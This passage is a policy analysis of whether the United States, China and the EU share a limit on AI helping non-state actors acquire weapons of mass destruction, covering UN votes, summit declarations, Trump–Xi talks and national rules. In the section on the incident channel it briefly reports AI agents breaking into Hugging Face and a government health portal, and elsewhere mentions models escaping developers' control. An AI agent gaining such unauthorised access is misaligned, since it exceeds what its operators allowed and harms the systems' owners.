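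The Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024: an American draft on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July. The United States and China each supported the other's draft. Both resolutions cover only non-military uses, and neither deals with weapons. In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, whose main contribution on AI was to prompt new institutions. The Compact promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly set up through resolution 79/325 (United Nations, 2026). The Compact also led to a scientific panel of 40 members.

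In late 2024 the First Committee came closer to the subject in a draft on military AI, which listed "proliferation to non-State actors" among the dangers to keep in mind. The phrase refers to terrorists getting hold of military AI, not to AI helping someone with weapons of mass destruction. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records 165 votes in favour, two against (North Korea and Russia) and six abstentions. Neither the United States, China nor any EU member voted against it or abstained.

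By December 2025 the American position had changed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports that the United States was one of five states that voted against that year's resolution on military AI, which 167 supported. The United States also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, on which China abstained. A third resolution, demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The nine states that voted against it included the United States, Britain, France and Russia, but not China.

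The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In June the UN's scientific panel had warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI or its malicious users (UN Geneva, *AI Governance*, 2026), and red lines were among the four priorities that Secretary-General António Guterres set out at the meeting (IISD, 2026). The delegations had other concerns. The American speaker, a White House adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues, while the EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

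After the meeting, the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary. The abstract on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the gaps in computing power and skills between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Weapons are not among them. Governments did not sign the summary, so even a strong sentence on weapons would have committed only the co-chairs.

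In November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the EU. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, gives 42 abstentions and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. The draft excludes military uses, and the dispute was over sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

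### The texts side by side

A text meets the first test only if all three powers accepted it and it is relevant to weapons assistance. The EU has no vote in the General Assembly, so for UN texts the table's EU column refers to its members.

| Date | Text | Words on weapons | US | China | EU | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | G7 code of conduct | All four kinds, and non-state actors | Yes | No | Yes | None |
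| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common text, loosely |
| Mar and Jul 2024 | Two General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI | None | Yes | Yes | Members joined | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | None in its safety paragraphs | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | "meaningfully assist non-state actors" (chemical or biological weapons) | Yes | No | Yes | None in full; a start on the threshold |
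| Sep 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI | Spread of WMD, including to non-state actors | Yes | No | Some members | None |
| Sep 2024 | Global Digital Compact | None | Yes | Yes | Members joined | None |
| Late 2024 | First Committee draft on military AI | "proliferation to non-State actors" | Not opposed | Not opposed | Members not opposed | None: concerns military AI |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | None | No | Yes | Yes | None |
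| Dec 2025 | General Assembly resolution on nuclear command | "human control and oversight is maintained" | Against | Not against | France against | None: a different limit |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Jul 2026 | Global Dialogue, co-chairs' summary | None among its areas of convergence | Attended | Attended | Attended | None: nobody signed |

The Blueprint for Action comes from a separate series of conferences on responsible military AI. Palayer and Bruun report that 63 countries adopted it in Seoul in September 2024, and that China took part in the conference but chose not to join. The United States later joined China in declining another declaration on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Its author thinks Washington prefers to write rules with allies rather than share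 the drafting with China.

Three of these texts deal with AI helping non-state actors acquire weapons of mass destruction, and China joined none of them. The texts that China did join mention biotechnology, refer to security in general, or leave the subject out. Bletchley and New Delhi are the only summit declarations that the United States, China and the EU all endorsed, and New Delhi, the later of the two, is vaguer. These texts are therefore weak evidence, at best, that the three powers have agreed on this limit.

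China's absence from the G7 code and the Seoul ministers' statement is weak evidence that it rejects the limit. China is not in the G7, so it could not have joined the code. The Seoul statement also covered outside testing of models, international human rights law and cooperation between safety institutes, any of which might have kept a government from joining. On the weapons themselves, the ministers cited obligations China already had under the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, which it has joined, and Resolution 1540, which it voted for.

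The American absences are easier to explain and also have little to do with weapons. The United States signed the most specific text in 2024, refused a text without weapons wording in 2025 and signed another in 2026. Its most consistent objection has been to the forum. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 the United States told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". A month earlier, according to CNews, the American representative at the Security Council firmly opposed global management of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation. President Trump himself rejected global AI rules in November. An American government with these views might accept the sentence from Seoul and still oppose its adoption by the UN.

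### Why longer lists bring vaguer words

Part of the explanation is that summit declarations usually need everyone's consent, so any participant can have a phrase removed. Suppose each government has a 98 percent chance of accepting a given sentence about weapons, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is about 57 percent in a group of 28 and about 17 percent in a group of 89. The 98 percent is invented, and real governments bargain and follow their allies, but unanimity is still harder to reach in a larger group.

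The newcomers also want different things. Before the Geneva dialogue the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is unsurprising because a country without a frontier developer has nothing to restrain and much to gain from access to the technology. It may also suspect that a limit on dangerous capabilities will become a reason to keep capable models from it, much as Romania and China once suspected the Non-Proliferation Treaty of protecting the lead of the states that drafted it. The Russian draft of November 2026 drew on this resentment, and 79 governments voted for it.

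The size of the group does not fully explain the differences in wording. At Seoul, the eleven parties to the leaders' declaration included no weapons wording in their paragraphs on safety, while the 28 parties to the ministers' statement agreed the best weapons wording of any AI safety summit. Bletchley, with 29 parties, had been much vaguer. The biggest changes between Seoul and New Delhi were in the subject of the meeting, which the host chooses, and in the American attitude to international rules on AI. The right host could perhaps get the weapons sentence into a long document again, as long as the document also offered something to countries that want access to AI.

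The General Assembly could demand human control over nuclear command because its resolutions need only a majority and no country can veto them, but four of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers voted against the demand. A weapons-assistance resolution that passed over American or Chinese objections would have the same flaw, since those are the two countries whose support it most needs. Resolution 1540 avoided both a veto and this lack of support by going through the much smaller Security Council.

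### The case for vague texts

Diplomats know that these documents are weak, but some people who want firm red lines still defend them. One is Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. At the ministers' session in Seoul, he called for an international consensus on red lines, a network of testing bodies to warn when a model approaches one, and agreed responses if it does. He suggested building the consensus by first reaffirming the Bletchley Declaration, because its signatories had already recorded their concern about biosecurity, cybersecurity and disinformation. The ministers' own statement is stronger, but China does not back it, so the declaration, which China signed, was more useful to him for persuading Chinese officials.

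Vague texts also lead to further meetings. At Bletchley the governments promised to meet again and to support shared research on frontier safety. The Seoul summit followed, with an interim scientific report on advanced AI and an agreement among eleven parties to cooperate on safety science. Without Bletchley, there might have been no occasion to write the weapons paragraph. Similarly, the Global Digital Compact led to the scientific panel. By July 2026, participants in a discussion co-organised by Brookings saw the main international reports on AI converging on a common list of issues, including biosecurity. Scientists may be able to put weapons assistance on the UN's agenda when governments have not, although the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising its evidence.

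This defence works only if somebody builds on the text, and the record is mixed. The Paris statement left out the ministers' plan for thresholds, and G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process. The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that. Vague wording can also hide a dispute. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but by September they were taking opposite positions on global AI governance at the Security Council.

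### What a signature proves

A signature shows that a government publicly endorsed a text's wording when it signed. This has some value, because other governments can quote the wording back to it and officials who want stricter rules at home can cite it. But a signature is not evidence that the government interprets the wording as others do, or that it will spend anything to act on it. China, the United States and the EU could all endorse a reference to "biotechnology" at Bletchley without finding out whether they agreed on how much help from a model is too much.

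A missing signature or a vote against is even harder to interpret. In December 2025 the Trump administration voted against the Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command. In November 2026 it reported an understanding with China on human control of military decisions. It evidently did not object to the principle and voted no for another reason, perhaps the forum or the demand itself. China's absence from the Seoul ministers' list could also have a reason other than disagreement in principle.

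New Zealand added its name to the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, so governments can join such texts late. China could do the same with the Seoul statement, or accept only its weapons paragraph in a separate text of China's choosing. Either step would commit China to almost nothing beyond what Resolution 1540 already requires, and would give the United States, China and Europe a common text that mentions weapons. They would still need to set the threshold that ministers left undefined in 2024.

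## What the United States and China have agreed with each other

The United States and China can also reach agreements directly, without the many participants that make summit declarations vague. Since May 2024 their leaders or officials have raised AI with each other at least seven times, and the two governments have published matching accounts of two results. In November 2024 both said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 both announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither result covers AI help with weapons of mass destruction. The official who has spoken publicly about that is Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, but the Chinese government's accounts of the 2026 summits do not repeat his remarks.

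### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva talks on AI in May 2024 achieved little, as Singer noted, and they probably did not cover decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Biden and Xi then met in Lima on 16 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House wrote that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both saw a need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary made the same point about human control.

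China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The statement mattered to Washington, which had spent months trying to overcome China's long resistance to nuclear arms talks. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing it. If those talks did not cover nuclear decisions, they probably helped by getting officials talking, and others drafted the statement later.

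The American and Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting match better than those of any later meeting. But they concern what each government does with its own arsenal, and neither covers what a private person might do with an AI model. Progress then stopped, and the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for about two years after Geneva.

### Busan and Beijing: an offer and a promise

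Xi made the next approach when he met President Trump in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. He proposed that the two countries work together on AI, telecom fraud, money laundering, illegal immigration and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reported that the White House's response was unclear. It also reported that several informal deals between the two governments had collapsed that year because they disagreed about the terms, which is a reason for caution about an unwritten understanding on AI.

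Trump and Xi went further in Beijing, where they met between 13 and 15 May 2026. Officials gave three quite different accounts of what they did about AI:

- China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue. It gave no details of the subjects.
- Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models … to non-state actors".
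- The White House left AI out entirely. Its fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and shared positions on Iranian and North Korean nuclear weapons.

The American fact sheet does not mention any discussion of AI between the leaders, although both China's foreign ministry and Trump's Treasury Secretary said they had discussed it.

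Bessent's phrase also covers more than weapons assistance. He spoke of keeping powerful *models* from non-state actors, which literally means everyone outside government. That would rule out open-weight release, which the Trump administration promotes, so he probably did not mean it literally. But Beijing would have had good reason not to repeat such a broad phrase, whatever it thought about AI helping terrorists with pathogens.

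Chinese statements around the summit left the agenda open. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety in China took this as a sign that Beijing would discuss a wider range of safety problems than Bessent had named. Chinese scholars differed on whether these should include weapons. Xiao cited the spread of attack capabilities in biology and cybersecurity to non-state actors, and Sun mentioned misuse by terrorists. Cai Cuihong's list of high-risk subjects for cooperation included cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and nuclear command, but not biological weapons. She also warned against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models.

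### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. On 24 September, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during an eighth round of trade talks in the United States. He did not say what the two teams had discussed on AI. The rest of his remarks, reported in the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), dealt with tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. Another state media report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave AI more prominence and used the standard diplomatic formula, describing the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. On the American side, Bessent concentrated on creating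 the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue, also negotiate tariffs. They meet often, have their presidents' attention, and can trade a concession on one subject for one on another, which the Geneva delegations could not easily do. But trade negotiators do not normally decide how much laboratory advice an AI model should be allowed to give. The arrangement also ties the dialogue to trade relations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

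### Washington, September 2026: almost the same words

Xi's state visit to Washington produced the first AI text of the Trump presidency that both governments published in nearly the same words. China's version is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", to hold the next exchange in November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, which the Singaporean broadcaster CNA quotes in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, uses the same wording with "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of AI.

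That substitution led to a dispute. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry declined to confirm the agreement. It responded that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could keep discussing the question, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Xinhua's English text uses "AI" throughout. The dispute is trivial, but it is a good reason to be careful with any understanding that only one side has reported.

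None of the eight items covers weapons assistance, though three deal with related subjects. In the third, the presidents agree that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The sixth records joint police work against drug traffickers, including cases that involved precursor chemicals. The seventh is about AI. The two governments included all three subjects in the same list but did not connect them.

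The closest Chinese wording is in the separate readout that War on the Rocks quotes, according to which the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI". That phrase covers a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen, but it also covers someone who makes a deepfake, so it does not show that Beijing had weapons in mind.

Xi said the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to develop the technology "for good" and keep it "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. But Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

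### New York and Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, a week before the next summit, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted to use the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, and keep human judgment in command. He added that both countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Reuters account, published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), contains nothing about non-state actors or weapons. Testing before release is the most useful of these items for a limit on weapons assistance, because it is how a developer finds out whether a model gives uplift. But an exchange of best practices would not oblige anyone to run the tests or to hold back a model that failed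 them.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It uses "the two sides agreed" for an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but attributes the statement on AI to Xi alone. The remarks it attributes to Trump concern the stability of relations and Taiwan.

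Xinhua's readout does not support press reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Nor does it mention the incident channel or the AI Dialogue session that the two governments had scheduled for that month. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the new Board of Trade, which came out of the same series of summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting.

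The American account of Shenzhen comes mostly from interviews. In the most important one, on CNBC on 20 November, Bessent reported the unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions. He gave two versions of the rule. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions". In the other, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone's choice of target is a military decision but may not be a major operation, so the second version may not cover it. Xi's phrase about human control is consistent with both versions and with many weaker rules.

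Trump's remarks that week were mixed. At the APEC summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but conceded that it had "some bad elements". Fox News reported on the day of the meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he told reporters that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects to global rules but is open to a deal between two governments. Xi's call for joint work on safety risks would fit such a deal, although his foreign ministry also wants the United Nations at the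 centre of AI governance. A bilateral deal would leave Europe out, and the EU is not a party to any of the existing bilateral results.

The same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on nuclear weapons. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Global Times' account of the declaration does not mention AI. According to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent described a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but that refers to governments' own arsenals. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

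### Where weapons assistance appears

The table sets the two governments' public accounts side by side from Lima onwards.

| Occasion | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI | Weapons assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, Nov 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | The same | Neither side |
| Busan, Oct 2025 | No known response to Xi | Xi proposes joint work on AI | Neither side |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing in the fact sheet; Bessent speaks of keeping models from non-state actors | A dialogue, with no subjects given | Bessent, by implication |
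| Trade talks, Sep 2026 | Bessent works on an incident channel | First AI dialogue under the trade mechanism | Bessent, as a subject for later |
| Washington, Sep 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel | Neither text |
| New York speech, Nov 2026 | Testing, human judgment, alerts | No Chinese counterpart | Not in Reuters' account |
| Shenzhen, Nov 2026 | Bessent reports agreement on humans in military decisions | Xi calls for joint work on safety risks and for human control | Neither side |

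Bessent made his most specific statement in September, when he said that future talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This was narrower than his phrase in May because it referred to dangerous capabilities rather than to models as such. It still differs from the proposed red line, because it includes cyberattacks, which the red line leaves out, and does not name chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He was also describing only what the two sides could discuss.

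The Chinese response in the same article was much more general. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone. He did not address Bessent's list. In November *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an article by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, included bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries. This was the reporter's description, not one attributed to either government.

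China's silence has several possible explanations. Beijing may not have agreed to the subject. It may have agreed but preferred the broad phrases usual in Chinese readouts. Or it may accept the limit but distrust the American framing, fearing that a promise about non-state actors would turn into pressure on China's open-weight developers. The last explanation fits Cai's warning and the breadth of Bessent's phrase in May, but it remains a guess about motives. Bessent gave Beijing some cause for suspicion when he said in the CNBC interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using, was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

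### What analysts expect the dialogue to deliver

Specialists commenting on the dialogue expect modest results, and their examples rarely involve weapons of mass destruction. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia had reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A terrorist's use of a model to make a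 weapon would count as a deliberate attack if the governments included attacks by private groups.

How much the channel can do depends on details the governments have not published. Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two sides would then need a common threshold for notifying each other and probably technical staff to run the channel. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. Berkowitz found no definition of an incident in the White House's announcement.

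Suppose an American company discovers that someone in China has used its model to work out part of a plan for a toxin. The company would have to tell Washington. American officials would then have to decide whether a partial plan counts as an incident, and pass on enough for the Chinese police to act without handing over the plan or revealing how the company detected the misuse. Triolo similarly says that the channel's durability depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. If the same person had used an open-weight model at home, neither government would have anything to report until somebody found the material. In both cases the model would already have helped, so a channel of this kind could limit the damage but does not replace a rule that developers must prevent such help.

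Analysts disagree more about the politics. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the Washington summit may already be close to the most the relationship can allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Both could be right, since a president who feels ahead may agree to talk and still refuse anything that would slow American companies. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

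This disagreement matters less for weapons assistance than for most other subjects. McGuire objects to limits that would affect the race, and a limit on weapons assistance would do so only if it required developers to withhold open models. If the two governments have not written down even this limit, rivalry alone does not fully explain why. They may simply not have got to the subject yet. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit" and considers starting it the realistic short-term goal. Sisson also expected no breakthrough in November, but thought that even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation.

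### The four tests

The results of the Washington summit pass the first test, common text, but only on the subject of talks about AI. Both governments published the same commitments, apart from the name of the technology. The commitments require little of them beyond holding another exchange in November and setting up the channel. Outsiders can check that the exchange took place only if the governments announce it, and they may never learn whether anyone uses the channel. Neither government has publicly set a threshold for what counts as an incident.

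The bilateral record on weapons assistance passes none of the tests. Only Bessent has described the subject, so there is no common text to which the other tests could apply. The understanding on nuclear weapons does better because both governments published it in 2024, but it also lacks a new duty and a way to check compliance.

The two governments have done more against another kind of non-state actor, traffickers of the synthetic opioid fentanyl. At Busan the United States agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent, and China promised in return to do more to stop the flow of fentanyl. The Diplomat complained at the time that the promise was vague. Eleven months later, China's list of results from Washington recorded several joint cases and dozens of arrests in the two countries. Trump claims that fentanyl arriving in the United States by sea has fallen by 97 percent.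 That figure is his own, but both sides can count arrests and seizures, so each has some way of judging whether the other is acting.

This record suggests that the United States and China can turn a loose promise about criminals into a working arrangement within a year, if one of them wants it enough to offer something in return. Fentanyl was already killing Americans when Washington made its offer. A biological attack with AI help is still hypothetical, and it could harm either country, so neither has the same reason to make the first offer. Prevented attacks are also harder to count than arrests, so the governments would have to agree on another measure, such as ChinaTalk's count of screened DNA orders or the number of models that developers test before release.

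### What readouts hide

The official accounts are better evidence of what each government wants the public to know than of what its officials said in the meetings. The White House omitted AI from its May fact sheet although the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on it. Leaders may also have discussed weapons in Shenzhen without either side reporting it. Officials may also overstate what happened. Bessent had reasons to present the trip as a success, since he led the American side of the relationship and was answering questions about chip sales in the same interview.

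How strongly public silence counts against a private agreement depends on how often governments keep such agreements secret. Suppose that, before considering the silence, someone thinks there is an even chance that Washington and Beijing have privately agreed on a limit to weapons assistance. If governments with such an agreement would leave it out of every published text one time in five, the silence should lower that chance to one in six. If they would leave it out half the time, the chance should fall only to one in three. These figures are invented, and the May fact sheet shows that omissions happen. One in six still seems closer to the truth, because both presidents had little reason to hide a promise to keep biological weapons from terrorists, which would reveal no secrets and make them look responsible. Xi has also had several opportunities to mention it alongside his calls for human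 control.

Secrecy would also defeat much of the purpose of an agreement on weapons assistance. Two presidents can keep a promise about nuclear launch decisions by giving orders to their own armed forces, but private companies would have to carry out a promise about weapons assistance, and they cannot follow a limit nobody has told them about. If the two governments have reached a private understanding, it will have practical effect only when each turns it into demands on its own developers.

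## What American, Chinese and European policies say on their own

A government can stop its own developers from helping terrorists without another country's consent, so the lack of a joint text would matter much less if Washington, Beijing and Brussels had each done so. Official documents from all three describe the danger of AI helping with weapons of mass destruction in fairly similar terms. Only the EU has imposed a legal duty on developers across its whole territory to address that danger. The American federal government mostly instructs its own agencies to run tests. China puts its warnings about weapons in guidance, while its binding rules concentrate on political content.

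### The United States: instructions to its own agencies

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to study how AI could help people develop CBRN weapons. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), it also required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold for models trained on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

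The Trump administration kept the tests of AI models for weapons capabilities. *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a race for global dominance in AI, but its later pages warn that the most powerful models may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in charge of testing frontier models with their developers. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that Biden's earlier National Security Memorandum on AI contained a similar provision. CAISI began in 2023 as Biden's AI Safety Institute. According to the House Science Committee (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it should evaluate.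 Testing for weapons capabilities is therefore one of the few parts of American AI safety policy that both administrations have wanted.

The plan does not bind developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. A company that refused to have its model tested would not break any rule in the plan, and the plan sets no test result that should stop a release. It treats cyberattacks and weapons as equal concerns. Curl estimates that the plan contains 125 to 150 policy actions, and says CAISI's tasks include evaluating whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points.

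The plan's biosecurity section comes closer to imposing a duty, but on people who order DNA rather than people who build models. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on the institutions' word. The rule would catch a dangerous design when someone tried to have it made, whichever AI model had produced it. But it would not apply to private laboratories without federal grants, and it does not cover chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

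State law goes further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow the approach they publish, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if the result could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. This is the closest American law comes to a threshold. The same definition covers serious cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. A developer can face a civil penalty of up to a million dollars for a violation, but the law does not directly forbid the release of a dangerous model. It also faces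 federal opposition, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers excessive.

In his best-known proposal on AI and biological weapons, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, also spoke in support of the idea, and suggests that it could be common ground with China. It would be a striking change of position for the United States, which rejected the convention's verification protocol in 2001. The proposed red line would have states oversee AI, but this system would look for secret government laboratories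 and would not limit what a chatbot may tell a private person. It might detect a suspicious purchase by a private group, but only after a model had helped.

### China: weapons in the guidance, politics in the rules

China's fullest statements on AI and weapons come from TC260, the technical committee that drafts many of the country's standards for cybersecurity and AI. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns that AI could greatly reduce the ability non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This describes uplift without using the term. Much like Resolution 1540, which covers means of delivery, the framework includes missiles but not radiological weapons. It calls for developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training, and for better tracing of the end use of AI systems. It does not specify how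 much help would be too much.

The Chinese framework lists 26 risks, and weapons of mass destruction share one entry with cyber weapons. The others range from biased training data to "cognitive warfare", and include the risk that certain countries may disrupt the supply of chips and software through export restrictions. The framework therefore classes a central part of American policy as a danger, alongside the amateur weapon-making that Washington also fears. The American plan similarly has CAISI examine Chinese models for propaganda. Both governments have mixed the shared danger with complaints about each other, which will make it harder to use the weapons passages in a joint text.

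TC260 issued version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremist groups and terrorists might benefit. They think it may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. China Daily explains that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include such knowledge. The proposed remedy is to keep sensitive data out of training. That cannot be enough, because version 2.0 also warns that terrorists could get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while it answers and so could find what its developer had removed from the training data.

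Neither version of the framework is binding. A commentator in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as having functioned more like a "declaration". Version 2.0 is more developed and includes five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The levels depend on how intelligent a system is, how widely people use it and for what, not on how much it could help with a weapon. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of supporting standards, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in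 China* reported on a version 3.0 and, earlier in the month, on a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

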